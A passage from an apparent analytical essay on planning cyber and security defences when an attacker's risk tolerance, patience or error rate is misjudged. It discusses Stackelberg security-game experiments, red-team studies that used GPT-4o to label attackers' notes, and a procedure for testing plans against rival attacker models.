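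If the company knows only that r is either 0.5 or 0, it should choose 0.37 over 0.60 only when it is at least 87% sure that the intruder is the cautious one. This depends on the prices. If complete protection cost about 187 instead of 50, mistaking either intruder for the other would be equally expensive, and above that price, overestimating the intruder's boldness would be the worse mistake.

Errors of realistic size matter here too. If a model misjudged the intruder as badly as GPT-4o misjudged the lottery players from Nanjing, estimating r at 0.36 instead of 0.13, the company would set protection at about 0.44 when it needed 0.55.

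A company can also misjudge an intruder's patience. Suppose it can make the database completely secure, but only for a limited time, and a risk-neutral intruder can either take the files now or wait and then steal the database without risk. If the protection lasts n months, the database is worth 100 × δ^n to the intruder today, where δ is the intruder's monthly discount factor. The intruder will settle for the files once this falls below their value of 40, which takes 18 months of protection if δ is 0.95 and just over 30 months if δ is 0.97.

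If the company mistakes the patient intruder for the impatient one, it ends the protection after 18 months. The intruder valued the delayed prize at 58 from the start, so it waits and takes the database. Until then, the company sees no theft and could easily conclude that the intruder has left. If the company makes the opposite mistake, it pays for about a year of unnecessary protection. Misjudging the intruder's attitude to risk would also give the wrong protection period, because an intruder with a factor of 0.97 and r = 0.5 would refuse to wait longer than about 15 months.

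### Attackers who make mistakes

The standard solution to a Stackelberg security game assumes that the attacker always picks the target with the highest expected payoff and breaks ties in the defender's favour. Ties are common because a defender with limited guards adds protection to the most attractive target until it is no better than the next one. Sinha and colleagues give an example with two guards and four targets. The average payoffs below follow from their numbers.

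| Target | Probability of protection | Attacker's average payoff | Defender's average payoff if attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 33% | 0 | −1.7 |
| 3 | 50% | 0 | −1.5 |
| 4 | 67% | 0 | −4.7 |

The attacker has no reason to prefer any of the four. The standard solution assumes an attack on target 1, so the defender expects to lose only 0.5. The defender would lose 2.1 on average if the attacker chose at random, and 4.7 if the attacker wanted to do as much damage as possible.

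The usual justification for the assumption is that the defender can change the probabilities very slightly to make the attacker strictly prefer the target that suits the defender. This works against an attacker who notices every small difference, but an attacker who follows quantal response chooses between two nearly equal targets almost at random.

The company has the same problem at a protection level of 0.60. A risk-neutral intruder who makes occasional mistakes would attack the database half the time, and the company's average cost would be 90 instead of 70. If the intruder's precision is β = 0.2, raising protection to 0.70 would cut the chance of an attack to about 12% and the total cost to about 77.

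Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues tested this idea on people recruited online (*Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games*, 2013). Their game had eight gates, modelled on the eight terminals of Los Angeles airport, with three guards behind them. Players saw each gate's reward, penalty and probability of being guarded, then chose one to open. Defences planned for a quantal-response attacker earned the defender significantly more than those from the best earlier method, which already allowed for some human error.

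Other researchers then beat the quantal-response defences with a method that limits how much the defender can lose from an attacker's mistake, in proportion to how much the attacker loses by it. The method doesn't try to predict mistakes. Their result raised the question of whether modelling the attacker was worthwhile.

Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, answered it with 547 people and 11,102 games. They kept the randomness of quantal response but replaced expected value with a simpler score for each gate:

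score = −9.85 × protection + 0.37 × reward + 0.15 × penalty

In the formula, protection is a probability and the penalty is a negative number. The weights come from only 33 players. With these weights, ten percentage points of extra protection deters players as much as cutting the reward by about 2.7 points, where the maximum reward is 10. A point of reward counts for about two and a half times as much as a point of penalty. For a gate with average protection, the ratio in an expected-value calculation would be about 1.7, so these players seem to have given too little weight to the size of the penalty.

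The new score predicted players' choices acceptably in 51 of 100 test games, compared with 8 for ordinary quantal response. In 13 of 22 further games, defences based on the score did significantly better than the method that only limits losses, and in one they did significantly worse. The researchers chose these 22 games because the competing methods recommended different defences, so the advantage would probably be smaller in a typical game.

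Nguyen and colleagues also tested 27 current and former members of an elite Israeli intelligence unit. These experts were closer to perfectly rational than the online workers, with an estimated precision of 0.91 compared with 0.77. Yet defences that allowed for mistakes beat those that assumed perfect rationality in all 22 games, 19 times by a statistically significant margin. Their advantage over the method that only limits losses shrank to six significant wins and three defeats, perhaps because the weights came from online workers rather than experts.

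A language model that assumes a rational attacker could therefore mislead a defender even when the attacker is a professional. But the experts played a short on-screen game that showed them the odds, so their behavior may not match that of real intruders, who have to guess the odds and may face prison.

### Planning for an attacker you have misjudged

In *Beyond Best Response* (August 2026), Rahman, Sayed and colleagues asked whether planning for a fallible attacker still helps a defender who is wrong about how fallible the attacker is. In their game, the defender places decoys on a network and the attacker, who cannot easily tell decoys from real systems, picks a target. The researchers simulated networks of 8 and 16 systems, with payoffs based on two versions of a standard severity score for software flaws.

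They planned defences for six assumed levels of precision, from 0.5 to 50, and tested each one against attackers with all six levels, which made 144 combinations over the four games. The defences that allowed for mistakes beat the one that assumed perfect rationality every time, but sometimes only very slightly. In the larger network with the newer severity score, the gains ranged from 0.03 to 0.49 points and averaged 0.19, when the defender's total was about −77.

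Most of the gain came from ties between the attacker's options. The perfect-rationality plan left five systems equally attractive to the attacker: three copies of one server and two gateways. Its predicted result was −76.92, but this fell to about −77.4 when attackers split their choices among the five. The defences that allowed for mistakes put decoys on almost the same systems in slightly different proportions. With the older severity score, the tied systems differed much more in how much their loss would hurt the defender. The perfect-rationality plan's predicted result was then −63.1, but the result against these attackers was about −80.

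Rahman and colleagues also tested 25 variations of the rewards, penalties and costs, and report gains of 46% to 175%. The variations include the original settings, so these percentages are hard to reconcile with the main results, where a gain of 0.19 points out of 77 is about a quarter of 1%. They recalculated and rescaled the payoffs for each variation, which may explain some of the difference. The gains in points are probably more reliable than the percentages.

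A further test tried one fixed defence, with an assumed precision of 2, against 18 attackers, including some that did not follow quantal response. Some made errors with a different statistical pattern, some accepted any target that was good enough, and some broke ties in whatever way hurt the defender most. The fixed defence did better than the perfect-rationality plan against twelve attackers, about the same against two, and slightly worse against four, by at most 0.24 points. Those four usually or always went for a single best target.

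The paper suggests assuming a precision of about 5 when there is no data on the attacker. It bases its range of plausible values partly on studies of human players, but precision depends on the scale of the payoffs. Payoffs in the airport game went from −10 to 10, while some in the decoy game were around ten times as large. A precision of 0.9 therefore describes a much less error-prone attacker in the decoy game than in the airport game, and the human estimates need rescaling before they can be applied to a game with different payoffs.

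None of these simulations varied the attackers' tolerance for risk or their patience. A margin for attackers' mistakes can, by luck, also cover some errors in estimating their risk tolerance. The company that raised protection to 0.70 to allow for mistakes would also deter an error-free intruder with r = −0.2, who is deterred at 0.67, but not one with r = −0.5, who is deterred only at about 0.75.

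### Inferring attackers' attitudes from their notes

A company could try to measure attackers' attitudes instead of assuming them. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, funds a programme called ReSCIND that looks for psychological weaknesses in attackers that defenders could exploit. Two of its studies used language models to extract data about the participants from records of red-team exercises, in which hired professionals attack a test network.

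Hans, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Loss Aversion in Cyber Adversaries via LLM Analysis*, looked for loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than gains of the same size. They expected loss-averse attackers to work harder at keeping access they already had. In a two-day exercise, participants kept timestamped notes on what they did and why. GPT-4o divided the notes of 17 people into separate actions, then classified each action as an attempt to keep access or not, with an explanation. It identified 6 to 27 such attempts per person, about 14 on average.

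The researchers compared these counts with the participants' answers to psychological questionnaires. People who said they liked taking risks made fewer attempts to keep access (correlation −0.43), but the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.065). In a regression that also included experience and two other test scores, the link with risk-taking just passed the threshold (p = 0.045), but the regression as a whole did not (p = 0.133). The reported statistics fit 19 participants better than the stated 17. With 17, the p-value for the correlation would be about 0.08.

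Even a more robust correlation would be weak evidence of loss aversion, because the questionnaire measured willingness to take risks. Two other scores measured how much a person's choices change when a problem is described in terms of gains or losses. These were closer to loss aversion, but neither was significantly linked to the counts. People may also protect their access because they are patient or thorough. More detailed notes would also give GPT-4o more actions to count, and the regression did not adjust for the length of the notes.

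*Detecting Ambiguity Aversion in Cyberattack Behavior to Inform Cognitive Defense Strategies* (Carney, Hans and colleagues, 2025) argues that intruders seldom know the odds they face, so their attitude to unknown odds may matter more than their attitude to known odds. The classic demonstration of ambiguity aversion uses two urns, one with 50 red and 50 black balls and the other with 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. People tend to prefer betting on the first urn whichever colour they have to bet on, so a belief about the mix can't explain their preference. An intruder with this attitude would rather face an alarm that works half the time than one whose reliability it can't judge.

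The data came from exercises in which each participant spent two eight-hour sessions on a network of about 40 simulated machines. A language model converted notes and network logs into a list of actions, using a method based on the earlier study. A separate program then scored each action using rules the researchers wrote. The score rose when a participant facing a lot of uncertainty chose a safe, familiar option over a less familiar one that might have gained them more.

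The program scored 1,583 observations from 29 participants, and 15% of the scores were above 0.5. An existing program for loss aversion gave higher scores on average (0.44 compared with 0.21), but none above 0.5. Carney and colleagues describe the new program as more decisive, but without an independent measure of each participant's attitude, we can't tell whether its confident scores were right.

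The researchers call the work preliminary and say they had little evidence to guide their choice of program settings. They also point out that participants had little reason to avoid uncertain options, because they lost almost nothing if one failed. Only some of the exercises included misleading files and risky shortcuts designed to bring out particular biases. Comparing scores between exercises with and without them would have been a useful first check, but the paper does not report this comparison.

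### Whether the labels reflect the labelling model

In both studies the language model only labelled actions, and ordinary statistics or a hand-written program handled the rest of the analysis, so neither study tested whether a language model can itself judge an attacker's attitude to risk. Limiting the model to labelling also leaves less room for projection than asking it directly how cautious someone is.

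The labelling model still often has to supply the purpose of an action because the notes don't state it. A model that treats backup plans as common sense might label an action as an effort to keep access when another model would label it routine maintenance. In the negotiation experiment, interests assigned in the prompt changed how readers judged the same transcript, so a model's own attitudes might also affect its labels here.

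If GPT-4o had added three attempts to every participant's total, the correlation with the questionnaire would not have changed. The correlation would change only if the bias varied between people, for example because GPT-4o overstated the caution in notes with long explanations. A constant bias would be more serious in the ambiguity study, where the results include the share of scores above a fixed threshold.

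Hans and colleagues had GPT-4o explain its labels so that people could review them, but they do not report how often human reviewers agreed. A basic check would be to have several people label a sample without seeing the model's answers. Researchers could also give the same notes to models with different attitudes, such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, and see whether the labels differ in the direction expected if the models project their own attitudes.

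The strongest test would apply the parameter-recovery method to notes describing what simulated attackers did. People should write at least some of the notes, because a language model might describe every attacker's reasons in its own terms.

### Keeping more than one model of the opponent

Analysts often have to act before they can measure an opponent's attitudes. Davis and Arquilla (1991), in *Thinking About Opponent Behavior in Crisis and Conflict*, recommend developing at least two models of the opponent and keeping both in use until the decision. This goes further than appointing a devil's advocate, whose objections a group can hear and then ignore, because analysts have to test any plan against both models.

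They also assume that an opponent's appetite for risk can change. Drawing on prospect theory, a psychological account of how people weigh gains and losses, they expect leaders to take more risks, even unreasonable ones, as those leaders become unhappier with their situation. If the same is true of the intruder, protection of 0.37 might be enough while the intruder is comfortable on the file server but too little once it expects the company to shut it out. The defender's own actions could then make an accurate estimate of r outdated.

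Arquilla and Davis (1992), in *Extended Deterrence, Compellence and the "Old World Order"*, applied two models to four historical crises. One describes a cautious opportunist who advances in small steps, and the other describes a leader who will take large risks for a grand goal. In 1935, when Italy was about to invade Ethiopia, Britain saw Mussolini as the opportunist and Hitler, his supposed backer, as the ambitious one. In Arquilla and Davis's reading, Mussolini wanted to rebuild a Roman empire, while Hitler's aims at that time were far more modest. They argue that Britain and the League of Nations could have hedged their policy if they had taken seriously the possibility that Mussolini was ambitious.

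The researchers chose the four crises partly because attempts to deter aggression had failed in all of them. The cases therefore can't show how often a second, more alarming model would have led a government to prepare for an attack that wasn't coming. In the company's case, the equivalent would be counting the loss of 126 but not the 15 wasted on protection.

An analyst who uses a language model can turn this advice into a short procedure:

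1. State the assumed traits. Write down the attacker's goals, r, patience and beliefs about the odds. If a language model made the forecast, ask it what the attacker would do at several levels of protection. If it expects the intruder to give up on the database at 0.45, and it accepts the stated prizes and odds, the implied r is about 0.35.
2. Describe at least one rival attacker who fits the same evidence but would choose differently. For the intruder who took the files, this might be one who is indifferent to risk but overestimated the alarm.
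3. Repeat the analysis with each attacker and mark the conclusions that change. Protection of 0.37 fails against a risk-neutral intruder, while 0.67 works against all three in the table.
4. Record each forecast as a probability, then compare it with what happens.

Some conclusions will probably still hold after the third step. When Rahman and colleagues ranked the systems on their network by how much each one mattered to the defence, the top five were in the same order whether or not the attacker was perfectly rational. An analyst could be confident about which systems to protect first and still be unsure how much protection they need. In the wargame where experts found the simulated Russia too measured, testing NATO's plans against a second, more reckless Russia would have shown which of them depended on Russian restraint.

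CNAS advises agencies to consider buying from at least two independent AI developers, partly so that they can use one system to check another. But several leading models of 2026 are close to risk-neutral, whether they choose for themselves or for others. Two of them might agree about an intruder because both assume the intruder is risk-neutral, so the analyst should specify the rival attacker's traits in the prompt.

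The fourth step can reveal a large error quickly. Suppose a model gives a 15% chance that intruders will try to get into the database in each of ten similar cases, and they try in six. If the forecasts were right and the cases independent, that would happen less than once in 500 times. Smaller errors take many more cases to detect, and a company may see only a few intrusions in a year.

Recorded intrusions are a biased sample of attacks. Intruders who stay hidden may never appear in the data, so the records can make attackers look bolder and less patient than they are. Red-team exercises avoid much of this problem because the organisers can observe every participant, including those the defenders miss. CNAS recommends building realistic test environments for AI systems used in national security, and these could also be used to test forecasts of attackers' choices. The organisers would have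 to penalise failure, or participants might take risks that they would avoid if they could go to prison.
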